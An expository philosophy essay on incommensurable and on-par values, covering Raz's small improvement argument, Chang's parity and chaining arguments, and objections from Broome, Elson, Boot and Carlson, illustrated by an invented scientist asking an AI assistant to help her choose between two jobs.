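# Incommensurable and On-Par Values When a Person's Goals Conflict

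## A conflict of goals that no fact settles

Two options are incommensurable in value when neither is better than the other and they are not equally good. Joseph Raz, a legal and moral philosopher, gave an influential account of this idea in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986). Ruth Chang has since argued that many such options are still comparable through a fourth relation, besides better, worse and equally good, which she calls parity. Other philosophers deny that such options exist and attribute their apparent existence to vague words or ignorance. The dispute matters for how a person can choose sensibly when two options serve different goals and no further fact makes either one better.

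Nadia, an invented research scientist, has a permanent post at £52,000 a year, near her mother and her daughter's school. She has also been offered a two-year post leading a laboratory 400 km away, at £60,000 a year. She describes both jobs to an AI assistant, which shows her that moving would be better for her career, while staying would be better for her family and her security. Nadia accepts all of this, which is roughly what she already thought, and then asks which job to take.

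People often bring such questions to chatbots. *LLMs as Oracles* (Cheng, Lam and colleagues, 2026) found that people increasingly turn to AI as an authority on personal matters, and *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (Anthropic, 2026) found requests for guidance in about 6% of a large sample of conversations.

### What Nadia is asking

The assistant has told Nadia that moving is better for her career and that staying is better for her family and her security. She also wants to know which job is better overall.

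Staying and moving are options she can choose between. Career, family and security are goals, and she can only choose a job that serves each of them to some extent. Ranking the goals first and deriving her choice from the ranking would take an enormous amount of work, as Chang describes in *Value Incomparability and Incommensurability*. To find out whether happiness contributes more to well-being than the pleasure of eating does, God would have to compare every instance of happiness with every instance of that pleasure, in every possible circumstance. God would have to compare a good romance with a favourite dessert, but also birthday greetings from a distant acquaintance with the best meal of a lifetime. Some comparisons would favour happiness and others the pleasure of eating, and some function that nobody has yet specified would have to combine the results. Two values might even be incomparable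 in the abstract while particular instances of them are easy to compare, so Chang concludes that philosophers can study options without first settling how abstract values relate.

This helps Nadia, who would gain little from a general ranking. Even if she established that family matters more than career, she would still have to ask whether living 400 km from her mother for two years is a greater loss than giving up a laboratory of her own. *Incommensurability (and Incomparability)* (Chang, 2013) gives the example of an emergency-room doctor who could save lives for 20 hours a day. If she stops at 16 and spends some of the remaining time on good meals, she has made no mistake about the value of human life.

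Any comparison also needs a respect in which the options are compared, which Chang calls the covering consideration. A stick can be longer or heavier than a billiard ball, but it can't simply be greater. Two careers might be incomparable with respect to well-being but comparable with respect to economic security. If the covering consideration is starting salary, Nadia's offer is better by £8,000 a year. The offer is also better if the consideration is goodness as a career for her, but that leaves out her mother. Answering "So which?" requires a wider consideration, perhaps how good a life each job would give her, taking into account what she owes her mother and daughter. Philosophers disagree about how much content this wider consideration must have. Chang thinks it must be a substantive value, whereas Raz, as Chang reads him, thinks a bare label such as "value" is enough.

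It is easy to reach a false answer by losing track of the covering consideration. Chang's *Introduction* to the essay collection she edited in 1997 describes a judge who must award a piano prize for musical talent and gives it to Anastice for her delightful phrasing. Phrasing is part of musical talent, but if Beatrice, who lost, is the more talented pianist overall, the judge's reason does not justify the award. People make the same mistake when they can't tell whether a thriller or a Bach concert will please them more and go to whichever is more novel. An assistant that told Nadia to move because the new job pays better would also be making this mistake, since it would have answered only a question about pay.

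Once the covering consideration is fixed, the three familiar answers are that moving is better than staying, worse, or equally good. Two options are equally good only if either can replace the other in any comparison with a third, which is why Raz could test for equality by slightly improving one option (the small improvement argument). Two jobs that are close in value, or that seem about equally good, need not be equal in this sense.

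Chang coined the term "trichotomy thesis" for the claim that if two things are comparable, the first must be better than the second, worse than it, or equally good. The thesis allows for pairs that are not comparable at all. Standard decision theory does not, because its Completeness axiom, which Wang (2025) sets out in *AI Agents and Hard Choices*, requires every pair of options to stand in one of these three relations.

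Most philosophers have taken the trichotomy thesis for granted, and some have built it into their definition of "incomparable". Chang objects with a thought experiment about a person who recognises only two relations, better and worse. Given two identical bowls of ice cream, this person finds that neither tastes better and concludes that they can't be compared. Everyone else will reply that he has overlooked a third relation, being equally good. The number of relations is therefore open to argument, and a definition can't settle that there are only three.

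### Incommensurable and incomparable

Authors differ in what they mean by "incommensurable" and "incomparable". The first term goes back to the Pythagoreans, who discovered that the ratio of a square's diagonal to its side cannot be expressed in whole numbers. Chang stays close to this origin and calls two things incommensurable when no common unit measures the value of both. For example, nobody can state the worth of intellectual satisfaction and of financial security in the same units. She calls two things incomparable when no positive value relation holds between them. A positive relation, such as "better than", describes how two things stand to each other, whereas "not better than" describes only how they do not.

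Raz uses "incommensurable" and "incomparable" interchangeably to mean that neither option is better and that they are not equally good. A reader who doesn't notice that Chang uses the words differently will think the two philosophers disagree where they do not, because Chang accepts that many values lack a common unit and sees no great difficulty for choice in that. Chang (2017) observes in *Hard Choices* that a lifetime achievement adds more to a person's well-being than a slice of apple pie does, whether or not any unit measures both.

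The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* uses "incommensurable" in Raz's sense, for options where neither is better and they are not equally good, and "incomparable" in Chang's sense, for options between which no positive value relation holds. The dispute is over whether the two words apply to the same pairs of options. They do if the trichotomy thesis is true, but if it is false, some incommensurable options are comparable.

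Some philosophers use "incommensurable" in another sense, for two values where a gain in one cannot make up for a loss in the other. In Chang's example, a person must decide whether to take a thrilling job in a city far from her friends. If exciting work is no substitute for close friendship, she loses something of value whichever option she takes. She can face this loss even when one option is clearly better. So Nadia might be right to expect regret in either job but wrong to infer from it that neither job is better.

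### Different goals and easy choices

Suppose instead that the distant post involved the same work Nadia does now under a slightly grander title, and that if she took it, her mother would be left without care and Nadia would lose custody of her daughter. Her career would still favour moving, though only slightly, and her family and security would still favour staying. The assistant's summary would not change, but the choice would be easy.

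So a conflict between goals of different kinds does not by itself leave options unranked. Wang writes that incommensurability "is a relation among options, not among objectives", and gives the example of preventing the Holocaust and eating a piece of cake. Each option serves a goal that the other does not, so economists would call both "Pareto optimal", meaning that no other option improves in one respect without doing worse in another, but nobody finds the choice hard.

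In 1997, Chang argued against two ways of inferring incomparability from the variety of values. Some philosophers held that Mozart and Michelangelo are incomparable in creativity because the values that make up creativity in music differ so much from those in painting and sculpture. Chang replied by inventing Talentlessi, a very bad painter whose work has the same kinds of merit as Michelangelo's, but very little of each. Mozart is plainly more creative than Talentlessi, so the difference between music and painting cannot be what makes Mozart and Michelangelo incomparable. Others held that two things are incomparable if each is better than the other in some respect. Chang's counterexample is a commute in which the train is more relaxing because it avoids traffic, and the car is more relaxing because it doesn't depend on a timetable. If the tracks are rickety and the trains wholly unreliable,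 the car is more relaxing overall, even though the train still avoids traffic.

Neither reply shows that all options are comparable. They show that anyone who thinks Nadia's two jobs are not needs a better reason than the variety of her goals, and that the assistant has so far told her less than it may seem. Chang describes a hard choice by three conditions:

1. one option is better in some relevant respects;
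2. the other option is better in other relevant respects;
3. neither seems to be at least as good as the other overall.

The assistant has established the first two conditions, which the easy version of the case also meets. The third condition makes Nadia's actual choice hard, and the important word in it is "seems".

### Why neither job seems better

Nadia's choice may be hard because she lacks information. She does not know whether the laboratory renews its two-year posts, what a flat there would cost her, or how well her mother will be next winter. She can settle the first two with a few telephone calls and can at least put a rough probability on the last. If one of these facts would decide the comparison, the assistant should name it and help her find it out. Wang separates this kind of hardness from hardness that would persist even if the person could predict exactly how each option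 would turn out. The remaining explanations all concern choices that stay hard after she has found out what she can.

Nadia's standard for a better life may be vague. Some men are clearly bald, some clearly are not, and for a few in between it is neither true nor false that they are bald, even if someone counts every hair. "A better life for Nadia" may have borderline cases too. If her choice is one of them, it is neither true nor false that moving is better, and likewise for staying. John Broome is the best-known defender of this explanation. On his view, more facts about the jobs would not help her, but she might make her standard more precise, for instance by deciding whether she means her life over the next two years or the next twenty. An assistant could help with that, as long as it did not present the more precise standard as the one she had held all along.

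There may be a ranking of the two jobs that Nadia cannot detect. Philosophers who take this view, known as epistemicists, hold that either one job is better for her or the two are equal, and that the choice is hard because she is, in the words of *Parity versus Ignorance*, "irresolvably ignorant" of which it is. Unlike an ordinary lack of information, this ignorance can't be fixed by asking someone. An honest assistant would have to tell her that one of the jobs may well be a mistake and that neither she nor the assistant can find out which.

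There may also be no ranking at all. Even if Nadia had all the facts and a precise standard, it could be false that moving is better, false that it is worse and false that the jobs are equally good. Those who accept this explanation disagree about how the jobs then compare. If the trichotomy thesis is true, the jobs are incomparable. Chang, who rejects the thesis, says that they may be on a par. As she notes in *The Possibility of Parity*, her opponents all accept the thesis, whether they appeal to ignorance, vagueness or incomparability.

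What Nadia may reasonably do next, and what the assistant should tell her, depend on how her options compare. Chang pairs each value relation with a response. If one option is better, a person should choose it. If the options are equally good, she may "pick" one, even by tossing a coin, and still act as a rational agent because her reasons support both equally. If they are incomparable, she can only "plump" for one. Plumping looks the same as picking from the outside, but Chang thinks it falls outside rational agency because the person's reasons don't determine how the options compare. Raz disagrees, holding that a choice between incomparable options can be rationally permissible.

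Nadia can't tell from her own evidence which of these situations she is in, because she would say "Neither seems better to me" in all of them. If the assistant replies that the decision is hers to make, and the laboratory renews nearly all of its contracts, the assistant has left her to agonise over something that one email might have resolved. If the assistant says one option is better when there is no ranking, it has told her something false about her own life, and she may well move house because of it.

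## Lawyer or clarinettist: Raz on incommensurable options

In *The Morality of Freedom*, Raz imagines a person choosing between a career as a lawyer and a career as a clarinettist, both of which would go well. Neither career seems better than the other, but Raz argues that they are not equally good either. If they were, a slight improvement to the legal career would make it better than the musical one, and the improved legal career still doesn't seem better.

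This is the small improvement argument. Raz was not the first to use reasoning of this kind. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy recounts, R. Duncan Luce published a version about preferences in 1958 and credited it to Howard Raiffa. Raz's version concerns value. Call the legal career A, the musical career B and the improved legal career A+, and keep the covering consideration the same throughout. The premises are:

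1. A is neither better nor worse than B.
2. A+ is better than A.
3. A+ is not better than B.

It follows that A is neither better than B, nor worse, nor equally good. The first premise alone rules out "better" and "worse". Ruling out "equally good" requires the other two premises and the substitution principle, that equally good options can replace each other in any comparison, just as a parcel heavier than one of two equally heavy parcels is also heavier than the other. If A and B were equally good, A+ would therefore be better than B, contradicting the third premise.

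Now let A be Nadia's offer and B her present post, and suppose the laboratory raises its offer from £60,000 to £61,000 and changes nothing else. The new offer is clearly better than the old one. If moving and staying had been equally good, the extra £1,000 would have made moving better. But moving for £61,000 still does not seem better to Nadia than staying. If she is right about that, and right that neither job was better before, the two jobs are incommensurable.

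She may still care about money. At £150,000 moving might well be better, and at £30,000 staying might be. Neither job is better across a range of salaries in between. If the jobs could only be better, worse or equally good, they would be equally good at one exact salary, and a pound more or less would make one of them better.

The argument depends on the accuracy of Nadia's judgements, and £1,000 might fail to move her because she can't detect so small a difference in how good her life would be. Chang (2012), in *Are Hard Choices Cases of Incomparability?*, offers a version that is less open to this doubt. You taste rocky road ice cream and mango sorbet, and all that matters is which tastes better to you right now, but neither does. You add marshmallows to the ice cream, which definitely improves it, yet it still tastes no better to you than the sorbet. In normal circumstances you have authority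 over how things taste to you, so it is hard to believe that one dessert tasted better all along and you failed to notice. As Chang concedes, careers are rarely like this, because they affect other people and nobody has that kind of authority over her mother's well-being. The dessert case makes it likely that ignorance does not explain every such choice, but it could still explain Nadia's.

Raz concluded that the options in such cases cannot be compared, and he based an account of human choice on this. Chang instead sees parity in these cases, and Broome sees vagueness.

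### Reasons that leave several options open

In "Incommensurability and Agency" (1997), Raz contrasts two conceptions of what people typically do when they act. On the rationalist conception, a person does what she believes she has the strongest reason to do. On the classical conception, which Raz defends, her reasons rule out some options and make the rest eligible, and she chooses among those by an act of will. Floyd (2016), in *Raz on practical reason and political morality*, quotes Raz's view that reasons are best described as "making actions eligible rather than requiring their performance on pain of irrationality". If another laboratory offered Nadia the same work, at the same distance, for £45,000, her reasons would exclude that job, because the offer she already has is better, but they would not settle the choice between the two jobs that remain.

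Rationalists object that this makes the final choice unintelligible. If Nadia moves while seeing no more reason to move than to stay, she can't explain why she moved rather than stayed, and her decision will seem to her like something that merely happened. Raz answers that her reasons for moving explain why moving made sense, and something else about her, perhaps a desire or a taste, explains why she moved instead of staying.

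Bridges (2023), in *Beyond 'Rationalism'*, agrees that people's reasons often leave several options open, but thinks Raz has conceded too much. A woman says she drove downtown to get a haircut. In most conversations, that is enough explanation. If somebody asks why she didn't take the train, she can answer that the new timetable is inconvenient, but she would have driven downtown for a reason even if she had no answer. On this view, Nadia can explain her move by saying that she wanted a laboratory of her own, even if she can't say why that reason prevailed. Her mother may fairly ask why it did, since Nadia deliberated for weeks, but Bridges seems right that Nadia can have acted for a reason without being able to answer.

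Raz's main argument for the classical conception starts from what he calls the basic belief, that people usually have several options, each of which they could reasonably take or pass over. Exact equality is too rare to account for this, so he infers that incommensurability must be common and must leave options eligible. Elson, in *What Does Incommensurability Tell Us About Agency?*, reconstructs a further step. Only a person's desires could plausibly rank all the options that her other reasons leave unranked, but Raz argues that desires do not give reasons, so the gaps remain. Elson thinks many of these gaps are really cases of vagueness, which would allow something close to the rationalist conception to survive. Chang accepts the basic belief but argues that it does not help Raz, because people may have several eligible options without any of them being incomparable.

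Floyd explains that when reasons leave a choice open, Raz gives a large part to goals, by which he means long-term pursuits such as having a good career or being a good parent. A goal that a person has reasonably adopted gives her new reasons, which grow stronger as she puts more time and effort into it. Someone who has been a clarinettist for 20 years, for example, has reasons to keep playing that she lacked at 18. This explains many choices between incommensurable options, but it explains less about Nadia's, because she has put years into both her research and her family.

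### The pear and the banana

Raz also gives an example that involves no long-term goal. A person may have a pear or a banana for dessert, and her reasons for the two are incommensurable, so both are eligible. She wants the banana and takes it. Raz says that, given what she wants, it would be "irrational" to take the pear. Chang asks how it could be irrational to take an eligible option.

One way to make sense of the remark is to treat the want as a reason. Raz at one point calls wants "very peculiar reasons" that count only when other reasons have run their course. But if wanting the banana is a further reason to take it, the person now has more reason to take the banana than the pear, and her reasons no longer leave the choice open. Raz would also be making an exception to his extended argument that wants are never reasons. He could avoid the exception by saying that the reason is what she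 wants about the banana, such as its cool creaminess. But that quality was already among the reasons for the banana when the two desserts were judged incommensurable, so adding it again would count it twice.

Chang suspects that Raz meant "want" only in a thin sense, in which anyone wants to do what she intends to do, even someone handing her wallet to a robber. If a person wants the banana in this sense, her want adds no reason to take it, but it creates a presumption that she will. She would be irrational to reach for the pear without a reason to drop that presumption. This reading removes the contradiction, but Chang objects that it treats incommensurable options exactly like equally good ones, since in both cases the person takes whichever she wants. Raz's own small improvement argument offers a partial reply. An extra £1,000 would oblige Nadia to take the offer if her jobs were equally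 good, but not if they are incommensurable.

An assistant could easily make the double-counting mistake. Suppose it asks Nadia which job she wants, and she says she longs to run her own laboratory. If the comparison already included the laboratory, the assistant should not count her longing as another reason to move. Her answer may still be evidence that the comparison gave too little weight to her independence, in which case the assistant should help her correct it.

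### Does "not worse" justify a choice?

A person who takes one of two incommensurable options has not taken the best one. The economist Amartya Sen distinguishes two standards for such a choice. Optimisation requires her to choose an option at least as good as every other, while maximisation, in Sen's sense, requires only that no other option is better than the one she chooses. If Raz is right about Nadia's two jobs, neither is at least as good as the other, so she can't optimise, but she maximises whichever she takes.

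Chang rejects it. She defends comparativism, the view that only a positive relation between the options can justify a choice, and "not worse" is not a positive relation. She contrasts practical reason with law. Brushing your teeth is legal because no law forbids it, and a Rotary Club's charter likewise permits whatever it doesn't prohibit. Such rules can permit things by default because they cover only part of life. Practical reason, she says, covers every intentional action, so no action can be justified merely because nothing counts decisively against it. If Nadia's jobs were incomparable, no choice between them would be justified or unjustified, and she could only plump for one.

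Chang does not believe that people facing hard choices are reduced to this. Someone who becomes a lawyer instead of a novelist seems to do so for a reason, such as needing financial security. Many of life's most important decisions are hard, and if they were all between incomparable options, they would fall outside rational agency. Chang finds this so implausible that she concludes that typical hard choices are not between incomparable options.

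The comparison with law is not wholly convincing. Tooth-brushing is legal because the law does not cover it, whereas Nadia has good reasons to move, such as the laboratory and the higher salary, and her reasons for staying do not defeat them. Raz can say that her reasons for moving justify moving, and that her reasons for staying would have justified staying. To rule this out, Chang must also claim that reasons for an option justify taking it only if they compare in some positive way with the reasons for the alternative. Raz denies this, and an analogy with club rules does not establish it.

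A more practical difficulty is that maximisation, applied to one choice at a time, can leave a person worse off. Suppose Nadia accepts the post at £61,000. Before she starts, she decides to stay in her current job instead, which is not worse. The laboratory then repeats its original offer of £60,000, which is not worse than staying, and she accepts. She has met Sen's standard at every step and ended up with the job she first accepted, at £1,000 less. Broome's response, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports it, is that this is not irrational if she repudiates her earlier decision when she changes her mind, and that the puzzle arises only if she endorses both decisions at the same time. Others point out that a career rewards sustained engagement, so someone who keeps switching loses what made each career worth choosing. Either way, Nadia needs to remember what she has already turned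 down, and an assistant that judged each change of mind separately would approve them all.

### Money for a month away from one's spouse

The career case depends on two options seeming hard to rank. In Raz's other main example, most people do not hesitate. Someone offers you a large sum of money to leave your spouse for a month. Most people would be indignant at the offer and refuse it. Yet many of them would accept a job that took them away from home, partly for the pay.

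Raz explains the difference by what each act symbolises. Work and companionship are both ingredients of a life, and people may legitimately strike their own balance between them, but taking cash for not seeing someone treats the relationship as something for sale. He also holds that the judgement that companionship and money are incommensurable itself expresses respect for the relationship, and that someone who does not make this judgement is incapable of companionship. Philosophers call this constitutive incommensurability, because the belief that the two goods can't be compared is supposed to be part of what makes the relationship the kind it is.

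Raz rejects the simpler view that companionship is worth more than money, for two reasons. First, if it were worth more, people should be as willing to buy companionship as they are unwilling to sell it, but they recoil from both. Second, everyone who gave up companionship for wealth would be acting against reason, and Raz thinks that most people, on reflection, do not believe this. They regard such a person's life as poorer in some respects and richer in others. He accepts that someone outside these relationships may rank money above friends without being mistaken, so long as she realises that the ranking disqualifies her from having friends.

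Chang (2001), in *Against Constitutive Incommensurability or Buying and Selling Friends*, tests the argument on a billionaire who offers her a million dollars to end her friendship with Eve. She agrees that a friend should refuse, but not that a friend must think the friendship and the money are incomparable. She argues that she could judge the friendship to be worth more than one dollar and still be Eve's friend. Someone who had never considered the question also wouldn't lose her friends if she read some philosophy and decided that friendship and money are comparable.

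Her most damaging objection is that incomparability is symmetrical. If friendship is incomparable with money, then money is just as incomparable with friendship, so it is hard to see how believing this expresses a high regard for friendship in particular. Raz also thinks the careers of lawyer and clarinettist are incomparable, but saying so does not express a high regard for the law. When people call a friendship "incomparable", they usually mean that it is vastly better than the alternative, as they might when describing a great pianist's Chopin. Raz might reply that the respect lies in refusing to treat a friend as a commodity, but a person can refuse that and still believe the friendship is better than any amount of money.

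Chang also disputes the claim that people who choose money make no mistake. She thinks someone who has every necessity but no friends or luxuries, and an equal chance of getting either, should pursue friends. She doubts that people would refuse to buy friendship if they could. You can't buy a shared history from a shop, but a lonely yacht owner would do well to accept if God offered a life with a friend in it in exchange for the yacht.

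She explains the refusal by saying that some goods are "emphatically better" than others. Her friendship with Eve is emphatically better than a million dollars if it is better now and would still be better however many dollars the billionaire added. She does not extend this to every friendship. She thinks a stiff acquaintance with the local butcher, kept up by remarks about the weather, is a friendship of a sort but is worth less than a million dollars' worth of ordinary goods.

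In an experiment by Jane Beattie and Sema Barlas (2001), described in an earlier edition of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, participants tended to choose goods such as friendship over money and things that money buys, and they found choices between such goods and money the easiest of all. Beattie and Barlas inferred that people were following a rule rather than working out a trade-off. This fits Raz's description of the refusal and Chang's equally well. But it suggests that the spouse case differs in kind from the career case, where people deliberate at length and either option seems permissible. Someone could accept Raz's account of the two careers but reject his account of companionship.

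Elizabeth Anderson reaches a similar conclusion about friendship and money, but hers does not depend on which relationships a person has. She is a pragmatist about value and holds that calling something good means roughly that it is rational to value it. If comparing the overall value of two goods would serve no practical purpose, the comparison is neither true nor false, and she counts the goods as incommensurable. Sometimes, she argues, a comparison is pointless, as ranking all works of art would be. Sometimes it is sensible to leave a choice to whim, as on a free Sunday afternoon. And some goods play such different parts in deliberation that it makes no sense to compare them directly. A woman who can save her dying mother only by giving up a friendship asks what she owes her mother and her friend, and does not need to judge which is more valuable.

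Chang replies that almost any comparison can acquire a purpose. Ranking a piece of doggerel against some subway graffiti would usually seem silly, but the judge of a youth art contest might have to do it. A person may choose dessert on a whim and still have reason to compare the nutritional content of the cake and the mousse. In the case of the mother and the friend, she thinks Anderson has assumed that comparing two goods means measuring them on one scale and maximising the total. One option can be a better way of fulfilling a duty than another without a common unit or anything to maximise. If that is right, Nadia may already be comparing her jobs when she asks what she owes her mother. Anderson's example is still a useful reminder that the comparison need not be about how much her mother is worth.

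### A scorecard that prices family time

Suppose the assistant offers Nadia a scorecard in pounds. If she moved, she would lose 40 weekends a year with her mother. The assistant prices each weekend at £200, so the loss comes to £8,000, which cancels the rise in salary and makes the jobs equally good on the scorecard. When the laboratory adds £1,000, moving comes out ahead, but Nadia has already rejected that inference. Changing the price does not help, because moving comes out £2,000 ahead at £150 a weekend and staying comes out £2,000 ahead at £250. Whatever the prices, a scorecard that gives each job a single total must rank one job above the other or rank them as equal, so it will misdescribe the jobs if they are incommensurable.

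Raz would also object to putting a price on each weekend. He thinks a loving daughter can take a distant job, since work and family are both parts of her life. Pricing the weekends turns that choice into the kind of exchange he thinks she should refuse, and Nadia might reasonably be offended to see it. Chang's argument allows the assistant to compare the weekends with the salary, and Nadia to conclude that one matters more, but neither of them needs an exchange rate to do so.

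Money has little value apart from what it buys. In Chang's example, a million dollars that would pay for a mother's life-saving operation is worth as much as the mother's life. If Nadia would spend the extra £8,000 in salary on a carer for her mother, it is misleading to list all of it under career. The assistant can price the carer and the train fares home, because both are for sale, and it can list the 40 weekends without converting them into money.

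## Mozart or Michelangelo: Chang on parity

Chang accepts Raz's small improvement argument but thinks the options in such cases may still be comparable. Her main example is whether Mozart or Michelangelo was more creative.

Suppose that neither was more creative, and that they were not equally creative either, because a slight improvement to one of them would not settle the matter. Chang imagines a sculptor exactly like Michelangelo but slightly worse in one respect of creativity, such as originality. She then imagines another who is slightly worse again in one respect, and she goes on until she reaches Talentlessi, whom she recasts here as a very bad sculptor. Her argument runs back up this chain:

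1. Mozart is comparable with Talentlessi, because Mozart is plainly more creative.
2. If Mozart is comparable with one sculptor in the chain, a small change in a single respect cannot make him incomparable with the next.
3. So Mozart is comparable with every sculptor in the chain, including Michelangelo.
4. Since neither of the two is more creative and they are not equally creative, they must be comparable in some fourth way.

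Chang calls this the chaining argument. Its second premise is the controversial one, and she defends it by arguing that the alternative is hard to believe. If a career in hang-gliding and one in corporate law differ in value, it would be strange for a tiny change to one feature of one career to leave no difference between them, not even a difference of zero. She assumes only that small steps preserve comparability, not that comparability is transitive. If she assumed transitivity, she would need no chain, since Mozart is comparable with Talentlessi and Talentlessi with Michelangelo.

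Even this holds only under two conditions. First, it must be possible to balance the relevant respects against each other. Many economists from the 1930s onwards held that nobody can compare one person's well-being with another's. On their view, if Ann has 10 units and Bob has 9, this situation is incomparable with one in which Ann has 9 and Bob has 10. But if Ann's 9 rises to 10, the second situation becomes better than the first, because Bob has more and Ann has the same. A small change in one respect has made incomparable situations comparable. Chang accepts this and allows that there may be real incomparability wherever balancing is impossible.

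Second, no step may introduce a new kind of value. Chang imagines raising a lawyer's salary in small steps from $82,000 to $515,600, then the average income of the richest 1% of American households. At some point the lawyer joins the upper class, which may matter to the comparison apart from the salary itself, so the chain no longer consists of changes in a single respect.

Nadia's choice seems to meet both conditions. Suppose the laboratory had offered her only £30,000. She would still have a laboratory of her own, but staying would clearly be better. Raising the offer by £100 at a time brings it to £60,000 after 300 steps, where neither job seems better. If no £100 step can make the jobs incomparable, they are still comparable at £60,000.

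### Is the chain a heap?

Chang's argument resembles the sorites, an ancient paradox about how many grains of sand make a heap. In *Heaps and Chains*, Elson (2014) gives a version about money. Someone with £1 is not rich, and an extra £1 cannot turn someone who is not rich into someone who is. Applying the second premise 999,999 times leads to the conclusion that someone with a million pounds is not rich. The reasoning fails because "rich" is vague, and Chang's may fail in the same way if "comparable" is vague.

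Chang replies that some arguments of this form are sound. For example, zero is a natural number, and adding 1 to a natural number always gives another, so however often you add 1, the result is a natural number. The form is unreliable only when the key word is vague, and she doubts that "comparable" is vague. Vague adjectives such as "bald" apply in degrees, whereas two things seem either to be comparable or not. She admits that this may not be decisive.

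She relies more on how people may settle the disputed cases. In her example, Jack has to sort things into two piles, and nothing practical depends on how he does it. Herbert is a borderline case of baldness, so Jack is free to toss a coin to decide whether he goes in the "bald" pile. If Jill puts Herbert in the other pile, she and Jack have nothing to argue about. But Jack is not free to toss a coin to decide whether Mozart was more creative than Michelangelo. If he and Jill disagree about that, the disagreement is real and each can offer arguments. Chang concludes that Mozart and Michelangelo are not a borderline case of "more creative".

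Elson grants this for the sake of argument but thinks it does not address the more threatening kind of vagueness. Someone who believes in incomparability can agree that Mozart and Michelangelo are not a borderline case. On this view, the two are definitely incomparable, Mozart and Talentlessi are definitely comparable, and the vague border lies somewhere between Talentlessi and Michelangelo. Similarly, a millionaire is definitely rich, although nobody can say which pound made her rich. If "comparable" has a border of this kind, Chang's second premise will seem obviously true even though it is not.

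A sharp border would not help Chang either. A single small improvement would then make a sculptor incomparable with Mozart, which her second premise denies. She would need an independent reason to believe that premise, and once she had one, the rest of the chain would add nothing. Elson does not claim to have shown that parity is impossible, or even that the argument is definitely a sorites. To show that it is a sorites, he would already have to know that Mozart and Michelangelo are incomparable.

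Boot (2008), in *Parity, incomparability and rationally justified choice*, attacks the second premise. He scores careers for salary and working environment, and considers one that scores 10 and 5 and a rival that scores 5 and 10. To build a chain, he starts from a poor career that scores 1 and 5. It is worse than the rival in both respects, so comparing them requires no trade-off. He then raises its salary one point at a time. When the salary reaches 6, the career pays better than its rival but still has the worse environment, so comparing the two now requires a trade-off. Raz and Chang disagree about whether such trade-offs are possible, so this small step introduces the problem that the chain was meant to solve.

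Nadia's chain is less open to this objection. Even at £30,000, moving is better in one respect, the laboratory, but staying is better overall. Boot also replies to such cases that a very large difference in one respect can make a small difference in another irrelevant, so people may be able to compare lopsided options but not evenly matched ones. That is possible, but having her own laboratory is not a small difference to Nadia, and she can still see that it is not worth a £22,000 pay cut and a 400 km move.

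Elson's objection applies to her chain as much as to Chang's, since a step of £100 might seem harmless only because the border is vague. Andersson also raises doubts about this part of the argument in *Parity and Comparability* (2016). The chaining argument therefore gives us reason to take parity seriously, but someone who already believes in incomparability can resist the argument without contradiction.

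### Differences with a size but no direction

People may find parity puzzling because they think of comparison as weighing. On a pair of scales, one thing is heavier, or lighter, or the two balance. In *Hard Choices*, Chang replies that there is no reason to expect values to behave like weights, because values have qualities as well as quantities. She starts instead from the difference in value between two options. If there is no such difference, not even a difference of zero, the options are incomparable. If there is one, it may or may not favour one of the options, and its size may or may not be zero. This gives four relations:

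- A is better than B if the difference favours A and its size is not zero.
- A is worse than B if the difference favours B and its size is not zero.
- A and B are equally good if the difference favours neither and its size is zero.
- A and B are on a par if the difference favours neither but its size is not zero.

The difference in tastiness between lemon sorbet and a saucer of mud is large and favours the sorbet. The difference between the sorbet and itself is zero. But the sorbet is tart and refreshing while a slice of apple pie is sweet and comforting, and you may find that neither tastes better. Chang thinks the difference between these two desserts still isn't zero, so they are on a par rather than equally tasty.

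Her rough test for such cases is that two options are on a par if they are very different in quality but "in the same neighborhood" of value overall. A thimbleful of sorbet is worse than a generous slice of pie, but an ordinary bowl and an ordinary slice are in the same neighbourhood. An original but poorly developed essay and a well-written but derivative one are also in the same neighbourhood if both deserve a B. Chang admits that the neighbourhoods must be drawn carefully, since one B essay can still be better than another, which is why teachers also give B-plus and B-minus.

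Parity also differs from the other relations in its logic. Unlike "better than", it is symmetric, so if the sorbet is on a par with the pie, the pie is on a par with the sorbet. It is also irreflexive, which means that nothing is on a par with itself, although everything is as good as itself. Finally, parity is not transitive. If you add whipped cream to the pie, you may still find that neither dessert tastes better. The pie with cream is then on a par with the sorbet, and the sorbet with the plain pie, but the pie with cream is better than the plain pie.

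This affects how people may break ties. Suppose a legal career pays more than another career, and the two are on a par in every other respect. Chang argues that it does not follow that the legal career is better overall. An assistant that decided Nadia's two jobs were "about level" and then used salary to break the tie would be treating parity as equality.

The idea of a difference that has a size but favours neither side is still obscure. Chang has compared it to the distance between London and Glasgow, which is 345 air miles whichever way you travel. In *Parity Defined in Terms of Betterness*, Carlson (2007) objects that distance belongs to a pair of cities, and that no city is "distancier" than another, whereas each option is good to some degree. One city can lie further north than another, but that difference has a direction. Perhaps options on a par differ in the quality of their value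 rather than its quantity, but Carlson then asks what separates them from options that are too different in quality to compare at all.

### Parity defined from "better than"

Carlson's remedy is to define parity without mentioning sizes or directions. His definition uses a third option that only just fails to be better than one of the original two. Suppose that £90,000 is the highest salary at which moving would not be better for Nadia than staying, and that anything better than the £90,000 offer would also be better than staying. The £90,000 offer then only just fails to be better than her present job, and it is plainly better than the £60,000 offer. Since neither her present job nor the £60,000 offer is better than the other, Carlson's definition counts them as on a par.

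More exactly, C falls just short of being better than B if C is not better than B and at least one of two things is true: everything better than C is also better than B, or everything worse than B is also worse than C. Two options are on a par if neither is better than the other and some third option meets one of these conditions:

- it is better than one of them and falls just short of being better than the other;
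- it is worse than one of them, and the other falls just short of being better than it.

Carlson proves that the relation he defines is symmetric, irreflexive and not transitive, as Chang says parity is. The definition makes her idea much clearer, but it doesn't show that any options are on a par. To argue that options which fit his definition are comparable, Carlson needs a strengthened version of the chaining argument, and he leaves open whether that argument is a sorites. He concludes that parity, if it exists, is the relation he defined. Raz could agree that Nadia's two jobs fit the definition and still call them incomparable.

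### Picking and plumping

Chang has another argument for parity that does not depend on chains. It starts from her view that different relations between options go with different responses. In her view, people pick between equally good options and plump between incomparable ones. She takes the idea of picking between equally good options from Edna Ullmann-Margalit and Sidney Morgenbesser.

Chang thinks that neither tossing a coin nor plumping fits a choice between careers. If law and philosophy were equally good for someone, it would make perfect sense for her to toss a coin between them, but it does not seem to. People sometimes conclude that they have most reason to take one of the careers, and they do not seem to be plumping when they do. They could not rationally reach that conclusion if the careers were incomparable. Chang infers that the careers stand in a fourth relation, which calls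 for its own response. In her view, a person can commit to one of the options, and this gives her a new reason to take it.

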